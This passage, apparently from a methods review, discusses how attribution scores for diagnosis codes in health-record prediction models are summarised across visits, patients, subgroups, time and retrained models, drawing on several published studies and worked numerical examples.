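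An attribution score is not a risk ratio, and it does not measure how much treatment would lower the risk. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) found such readings in published papers, including the claim that a feature with a higher score is more important for "the underlying phenomenon". It concludes that no standard attribution method supports these readings without strong assumptions about how the data arose. Some methods do permit a causal reading, but the user must first supply a correct diagram of which variables affect which, and nobody has such a diagram for thousands of medical codes.

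*FADO* (2026) tries to address this by training a transformer on simulated datasets in which the effect of changing each variable is known. The transformer then estimates those effects directly from a new table of data. Its accuracy depends on how well the simulations match the real world, and it works on tables, not on sequences of visits. But it distinguishes the features a model uses from the ones a person should change, which explanations of health records often confuse.

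The same limits apply to low scores. Diabetes ranks near the bottom of the 78-year-old's explanation, but that gives his doctor no reason to treat it less carefully.

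## Summarising a code across visits and patients

Because a code can have a different score in every record, researchers often combine its scores into a cohort-level summary, which is one value or distribution across many patients. A summary is easier to read than thousands of separate explanations and evens out some of the oddities of single records. But it depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as whether to give equal weight to each occurrence of the code or to each patient.

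### What an average counts

Suppose two patients in a cohort have E11.9. The code appears at ten of the first patient's visits, with a score of 0.1 each time, and at only one of the second patient's visits, with a score of 0.9. The average over occurrences is

(10 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 11 = 0.17

and the average over patients is

(0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.50

The first average describes a typical appearance of the code, and the second describes a typical patient who has it. If hypertension scored 0.3 at every appearance, it would rank above diabetes by the first average and below it by the second.

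The averages differ because the patient with more occurrences has lower scores. In general,

average over occurrences = average over patients + cov(*n*, *a*) / average *n*

where *n* is a patient's number of occurrences and *a* is the patient's mean score. The covariance, cov(*n*, *a*), is negative when patients with more occurrences tend to have lower scores. With attention weights, we should expect it to be negative, because repeated occurrences and longer records both reduce the weight on each occurrence. The average over occurrences will then be the lower of the two for reasons that have nothing to do with diabetes.

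Another option is to add up each patient's scores, which gives 1.0 and 0.9 and puts the first patient slightly ahead. The analyst could also count people without the code as zero, which favours common codes. If the cohort also contains eight people without diabetes, the average over all ten people is then 0.10.

Averaging can also cancel out opposite effects. A code that contributes +0.4 in half the patients and −0.4 in the other half averages zero, the same as a code the model ignores. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4, which distinguishes the two codes but loses the direction.

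Scores can vary this much within a single real patient. *Risk factor identification for incident heart failure* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2021) scores every entry in two patients' records from 0 to 1 for its importance to the predicted risk. In the younger patient, J44.1, the code for a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), appears seven times between the ages of 50 and 53, with scores of 0.10, 0.01, 0.99, 0, 1, 1 and 0.01.

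| Summary of the seven scores | Value |
|---|---|
| First occurrence | 0.10 |
| Last occurrence | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.44 |
| Highest | 1.00 |

Depending on the summary used, these flare-ups appear either barely important or as important as anything else in the record. The choice of summary makes less difference for the older patient's diuretics, because 18 of the 23 diuretic entries score above 0.9.

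Some of the variation in J44.1 may be arbitrary. The method searches for a small set of entries that preserves the prediction, with a penalty for each entry kept. If several J44.1 entries carry the same information, the method needs only some of them, and which ones it keeps may be random. Repeating the search on the same patient would show how often this happens.

### What averaging steadies

Averaging over patients removes some effects of retraining but not others. The table shows this for the invented crossed check described earlier, with each copy's scores averaged over the two patients.

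| Code | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Insulin use | 2.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

The copies give hypertension different scores in each patient, but these differences nearly cancel when the scores are averaged across patients. The averages for insulin use remain far apart because copy 2 gives the code a high score in both patients.

For a cohort of *N* patients, the variance of the average is

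(patient variance + remainder variance) / *N* + copy variance

Adding patients reduces the uncertainty from sampling patients but not the uncertainty from retraining the model. A confidence interval based on a single trained model therefore narrows as the cohort grows, even if a retrained copy would give a value far outside it.

### One value per patient

In the liver cancer study, Li and colleagues averaged each code's RETAIN score over a patient's encounters and then over patients, which would give E11.9 a value of 0.50 in the example above. Averaging within each patient first suits their data because it keeps frequent attenders from dominating the results, and patients with fatty liver disease had 57 encounters on average. They then ranked the codes as risk factors or protective factors. RETAIN scores can be positive or negative, so a code with opposite effects in different patients could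 end up in the middle of the ranking.

Rao and colleagues also used one value per patient in their heart failure study, but took it from the code's first appearance. Their British database records drugs in six-week increments, so most entries are drugs. Using only the first appearance stops a long course of tablets from outweighing a single diagnosis, but it also discards the code's later appearances. For a chronic disease such as diabetes, the first code may come many years before the prediction, when the patient had few other conditions.

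The relative contribution is a code's average contribution in patients with heart failure divided by its average in patients without it, so it doesn't show how large either average is. The contributions being averaged can't exceed 0.5. A code that averages 0.40 in both groups has a relative contribution of 1.00, while one that averages 0.012 in patients with heart failure and 0.010 in those without has a relative contribution of 1.20. The second code ranks higher even though the model hardly uses it. Reporting both averages beside the ratio would prevent readers from mistaking a high ratio for a large contribution.

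Rao and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals reflect differences between patients but not the copy variance, so they can't show whether a retrained model would still rank heart attacks above strokes.

### Rare codes

A ranking of codes by average score tends to have rare codes at both ends. Suppose 1,000 codes each appear in ten patients, their true averages are all zero, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 between patients. About 110 of the codes will still average above 0.2 or below −0.2 by chance. A code that appears in 1,000 patients would almost never average that far from zero under the same assumptions.

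Li and colleagues excluded codes that appeared in fewer than 10 patients, but that limit is too low to prevent the problem. A much higher one might have left few codes, because the cohort had only 272 patients with liver cancer, each matched to one control. Rao and colleagues analysed only codes found in at least 5% of patients, or roughly 2,000 people before they set aside uncertain predictions. A history of ischaemic stroke only just qualified, at 5.1% of patients. A strict limit makes the averages steadier but leaves rare, dangerous conditions without a summary.

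Du and colleagues reduce the scores of rare tokens gradually. For BERT-LER, they average a token's contributions over the test set and then calculate

adjusted score = average score × max(0, 1 − *k*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of times the token occurs and *k* is a threshold set by the user. The chart for worsening asthma has a minimum frequency of 30. With *k* = 30, the formula has this effect:

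| Occurrences | Share of the average that remains |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 300 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 99% |

A token with an average of 0.5 and 40 occurrences drops to 0.125. It then ranks below a token with an average of 0.2 and 600 occurrences, which keeps 0.19. The correction is sensible, but *n* counts occurrences, not patients. Sixty prescriptions for one person therefore count as much as one prescription for each of sixty people, although the first case provides evidence about only one patient.

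The formula also lowers the scores of treatments that have several codes, such as albuterol inhalers. A drug with 120 occurrences under one code would keep 75% of its average, but if those occurrences were split equally among four codes, each code would have 30 and an adjusted score of zero. Du and colleagues advise looking at the codes together, but the adjustment may already have removed some of them from the chart. It would be better to group the codes first, add up their contributions within each patient, and then average over patients.

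A further weakness is that the formula ignores how consistent the scores are. Statisticians often shrink uncertain averages towards zero with a different factor:

share that remains = *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²)

Here *n* is the number of patients, σ² is the variance of the code's scores between patients, and τ² is the variance of the true averages between codes. With ten patients and a τ of 0.1, 38% of the code's average is kept if its scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and 91% if the standard deviation is 0.1.

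The number of patients would also help readers judge surprising results. COPD ranks high among BERT-LER's predictors of worsening asthma, although the study protocol excluded people with evidence of COPD before the prediction date. The COPD codes presumably come from people the exclusion missed, who may be few and unusual.

### Opposite effects and spread

Du and colleagues rank tokens by the size of their average contribution, so positive and negative contributions cancel before the ranking. A drug that contributes +0.4 in half the patients and −0.4 in the other half would rank last. For tokens that rank high, they show the median and the interval that contains the middle 68% of scores, and on one chart they also give the number of occurrences.

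A 68% interval can still miss an important subgroup. In the earlier example of 100 patients with diabetes, the code contributed 0.02 in the 30 who had had a heart attack and 0.10 in the others, so the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.10 and show the difference. If only 10 patients had had a heart attack, both ends of the interval would be 0.10, and the chart would not show the subgroup. An interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile would include it.

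Laboratory tests are especially prone to cancellation, because high and low results of the same test can have opposite effects. Du and colleagues therefore divide each test into low, moderate and high results before comparing it with other tokens. They also rank the tests separately, by the slope of a straight line fitted to each test's contributions across the ten percentile bands. If low results contribute −0.2 and high results +0.2, the average is zero but the slope is positive. The slope can miss the effect of a test like potassium, where both extremes are dangerous. Contributions of +0.2 at both ends and zero in the middle give a flat line, though the division into three groups would show the pattern.

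The scores in the combined ranking also have different baselines. For a diagnosis or a drug, BERT-LER's baseline is a vector of zeros. Every record includes demographic tokens, so for these Du and colleagues use the average vector of the category, such as the average over all sexes in the data. For laboratory results, they use the middle percentile band. Each choice is reasonable, but the scores for diabetes and for being female are not directly comparable, because the first measures a departure from no code at all and the second measures a departure from the average sex.

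Du and colleagues acknowledge that their checks of the explanations are qualitative and leave formal tests of faithfulness and stability to future work. Their intervals therefore describe how one trained model's scores vary and don't show how much the chart would change if the model were retrained.

### Subgroups and time

Dividing the patients into groups preserves some of the context that a single average removes. In the liver cancer study, high body mass index and type 2 diabetes ranked high in all patients, while in women specifically, rheumatoid arthritis had positive scores and kidney stones had negative ones. The sexes seem to differ in ways that affect the model. With the last two years of records hidden, the area under the ROC curve in women was 0.927 for a network trained on women and 0.834 for one trained on men.

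If each sex has its own network, however, a difference between the two rankings could also come from training. Li and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which trains five networks on different parts of the data, so they could have compared the codes' rankings across the five with little extra work.

Treatment can affect a disease's relative contribution as much as sex does. Rao and colleagues calculated the relative contributions of diseases separately for patients who took a given drug and those who did not. In 16 of 19 comparisons, the value was lower for treated patients than for everyone with the disease. An overall figure for hypertension therefore depends partly on how many people in the cohort take blood pressure drugs, and the same model could give a different figure in a hospital with different prescribing habits.

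Summaries can also change over time because the patients change. In *A deep learning model to dynamically predict cancer-associated thromboembolism* (2026), He, Zheng and colleagues trained a transformer on records of US veterans with cancer to predict blood clots in each of the four quarters after treatment began. They applied integrated gradients and aggregated the results over all patients in each quarter. Low levels of the blood protein albumin stood out in the first three quarters, and shortness of breath in the fourth.

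Separate summaries are useful here because the signs of an imminent clot may differ from those of a distant one. But patients left the cohort when they had a clot, died or dropped out, so their number fell from 80,808 in the first quarter to 57,084 in the fourth. The records also grew, from an average of 157 entries to 429. Either change could alter a code's average even if the model responds to the code in the same way.

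Suppose shortness of breath contributes 0.1 in each of 60 patients with early cancer and 0.4 in each of 40 with advanced cancer. The average is 0.22. If 20 of the patients with advanced cancer have left by the fourth quarter, the average falls to 0.175, although no remaining patient's score has changed. Following only the patients who stay for all four quarters would avoid this, but they are likely to be healthier than the rest. He and colleagues could report both averages.

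The ranking of codes also depends on how researchers aggregate the scores. A code that contributes 0.01 in each of 1,000 patients has a total of 10, and one that contributes 0.3 in each of 20 patients has a total of 6. The first code ranks higher by total, but the second ranks higher by average.

What a high average could mean depends partly on how long before the outcome the code was recorded. A code recorded shortly before a cancer diagnosis may be an early symptom of the cancer. The liver cancer study addressed this by training separate models on records that excluded the last six months, one year, two years or four years before the diagnosis. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.966 with six months excluded to 0.906 with four years excluded. A code that ranks high only in the six-month model is more likely to be a sign of existing cancer than one that ranks high in all four.

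### Distilling a model into fixed coefficients

Researchers can build a simpler model in which each code has a fixed coefficient, instead of averaging scores that vary. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate the predictions of a large trained model (the teacher). In the 2021 heart failure study, Li and colleagues used a version of BEHRT as the teacher, with records from 788,880 British patients. They trained the student with equal weight on BEHRT's predictions and the actual outcomes.

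The student has two parts. The first is a weighted sum,

additive risk = *c*₁*e*₁ + *c*₂*e*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*e*ₙ

where *e*ᵢ is 1 if code *i* appears anywhere in the record and 0 if it doesn't. A coefficient such as *c*₁ is the same for every patient, and repeated occurrences make no difference. The second part is a recurrent network that reads the codes in order, together with the patient's age, and produces a single number for the context. A final classifier turns the two results into a predicted risk.

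The student predicted heart failure about as well as BEHRT, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. The contextual part was much better than the additive part at separating patients who developed heart failure from those who did not, as the additive values of the two groups overlapped substantially. The additive part, which stays constant, is therefore less informative. Even a constant coefficient can affect the predicted risk by different amounts. When the contextual value was very low, the classifier was almost certain that the patient would not develop heart failure, and the additive part had little effect on the prediction.

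Li and colleagues included context in the summary by comparing the average contextual value of people with and without each disease, within age groups. Unlike relative contributions, this comparison includes people who don't have the code. Of 1,533 diagnosis codes, 598 were associated with higher risk on both the additive and the contextual measure, and 379 with lower risk on both. The researchers call the interpretation unclear for diseases where the two measures disagreed.

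They express the comparison as a ratio, which is questionable because the contextual values have no natural zero. The values run from about −9.5 to −4. If people without a disease average −8 and people with it average −6, the ratio is −8/−6 = 1.33. Adding 10 to every value, with a matching adjustment in the classifier, would leave the predictions unchanged but change the ratio to 2/4 = 0.5. The difference between the averages would be 2 in both cases.

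Retraining could change the coefficients too, particularly for codes that occur together. E11.9 and diabetes drugs, with a correlation of 0.63, were one of only 19 pairs above 0.6 among the student's 1,898 codes. Li and colleagues are not worried about this because their training method penalises large coefficients. The penalty should help, since in the earlier example of two insulin codes, a penalty on squared coefficients would push both copies towards an even split of 0.4 and 0.4. But the recurrent network can also capture part of a code's effect, and different students might divide that effect differently between the network and the coefficients. Li and colleagues measured the uncertainty in the student's predictions, but not how much the coefficients vary across retrained students.

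The coefficients and the 0-to-1 scores for individual entries also describe the student, not BEHRT, which may rely on different codes.

### When the surrogate differs from the original

This problem is worse when the copy is a poor match. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) explained CLMBR-T-Base, Stanford's large model of health records, using a surrogate, a separate model trained to imitate its output. Their surrogate is a small transformer, because simpler models such as logistic regression can't capture the timing of events in a long record. They trained it to reproduce the large model's yes-or-no predictions of long hospital stays and transfers to intensive care, then used SHAP to find the influential entries.

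To summarise the explanation, they compared the influential entries with lists of clinically validated predictors:

ratio = occurrences of validated codes / occurrences of all codes in the explanation

The ratio was 0.31 for long stays (2,257 of 7,296 occurrences) and 0.27 for intensive care (1,985 of 7,305). A cohort-wide ratio should be steadier than any one code's score, but it doesn't show the size or direction of any code's effect.

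The ratio also gives extra weight to whatever hospitals record most often. Heart rate alone accounts for 806 of the 2,257 validated occurrences for long stays. Diastolic blood pressure, the lower number in a reading, is among the five most frequent codes in both tasks but isn't on either list, although the upper number is. More importantly, the ratio needs a comparison value. If 30% of all entries in the records are on the list, randomly chosen entries would score about 0.30. Huang and colleagues consider the ratios evidence of clinical alignment, but without that comparison we can't tell whether they are better than chance.

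The researchers acknowledge that the surrogate may not match the original model. The mismatch looks severe for intensive care, where the surrogate had 25% recall, 100% precision and 99.38% accuracy. Those figures fit a test set of 487 patients in which CLMBR-T-Base flagged four people and the surrogate flagged only one of them. Explanations from this surrogate are therefore weak evidence of why the original model flagged someone. A second surrogate might also rank the codes differently, but the researchers did not test this.

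### Concepts shared across patients

Grouping related codes can make a summary more stable without replacing the original model. In the insulin example, the two copies give each code a different contribution, but when a patient has both codes, the contributions add up to 0.8 in either copy. A combined score for insulin treatment would therefore stay the same after retraining for these patients. For patients with only one of the codes, the score would still be 0.7 in one copy and 0.1 in the other.

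Yeo and colleagues learn the groups from the data. Their Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder represents each of a trained model's internal vectors as a combination of a few components from a dictionary of 1,280. It learns the dictionary by reconstructing the original vectors. Each component has a short list of variables and up to four time windows. Some components correspond to familiar conditions, such as respiratory failure or shock that requires drugs to raise the blood pressure. A second network then selects the components that drive each patient's prediction.

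The dictionary is the same for every patient, so a component always involves the same variables, but its timing, strength and importance can vary between patients. This separates what the model can detect from how much that matters in a particular case, whereas a code's average combines the two.

Unlike the other studies in this section, Yeo and colleagues also measured how reproducible their summaries were. When they repeated the whole procedure, matched components shared 77% of their variables. When they kept the dictionary and retrained only the selector, the two sets of 64 most important components had a Jaccard similarity of 0.708, meaning about 53 of the 64 were the same. The predictive model itself appears to have stayed fixed in these tests. A dictionary belongs to one trained model, so a hospital that retrains its model would need a new dictionary, and the old and new dictionaries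 could agree less closely than those in these tests.

In deletion tests on four of five model designs, deleting the inputs the method ranked highest changed predictions more than deleting those chosen by attention, integrated gradients or five other methods. On the fifth design, the method did worse than the best gradient method, scoring 0.016 against 0.071. The researchers attribute this to the design, which mixes information from different variables too thoroughly.

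The reader loses the individual code. Diabetes might belong to several components, none of which is simply diabetes. A language model names the components, and four clinicians rated a sample of 30 names for plausibility, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The component-based explanations clearly beat lists of individual scores only when they included these names. The method has so far worked on about 130 variables over 48 hours of intensive care, so its results may not carry over to decades of diagnosis codes.

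### What a report on a code should state

A useful report gives enough detail for another team to repeat the calculation and see whether a different result comes from different patients or a different model. The table shows an example for E11.9, with invented numbers. Effects are in percentage points of predicted risk.

| Item | Entry for E11.9 |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Fall in the predicted five-year risk of heart failure after deleting every E11.9 |
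| Unit | One value per patient |
| Number | 1,000 patients with the code, 9,400 occurrences |
| Spread | Median 7, 10th to 90th percentile 1 to 13, negative in 4% of patients |
| Subgroups | Median 9 in 700 patients without a heart attack, 2 in 300 patients with one |
| Time before the outcome | Last six months of records hidden; median 8 if the first code is over five years old, 5 if it is newer |
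| Retraining | Overall median between 6 and 8 in ten copies; difference between the heart attack groups between 5 and 8 |

The analyst should choose the subgroups before looking at the scores, because if they try enough ways to divide 1,000 patients, some will show a large difference by chance. If the report combines several codes, it should list them all so readers know whether "diabetes" includes E11.65 or diabetes drugs.

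The entry for retraining should cover the differences between subgroups as well as the overall value. Diabetes can add about 7 points on average in every retrained copy of the model, even if the patients it affects most differ from copy to copy. If the sign of a subgroup difference varies across the ten copies, the report should give the overall value and leave the difference out of its conclusions.
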